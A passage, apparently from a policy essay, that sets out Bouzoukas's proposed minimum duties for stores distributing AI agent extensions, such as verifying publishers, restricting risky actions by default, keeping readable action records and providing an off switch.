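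Bouzoukas would place minimum duties on the stores. A store would have to verify publishers, keep track of versions, restrict risky actions by default and give users a readable record of what each extension did. It would also have to provide a working off switch and notify users when it removed an extension for abuse. The records could help a traveller prove what her agent did, though none of these duties concerns commissions. A store could add a question about third-party payments when it verifies the vendor. Governments could require all this when they buy agents for public services, without passing a new law. The threat of removal from the store may influence a two-person vendor more than a regulator that doesn't know the vendor exists.
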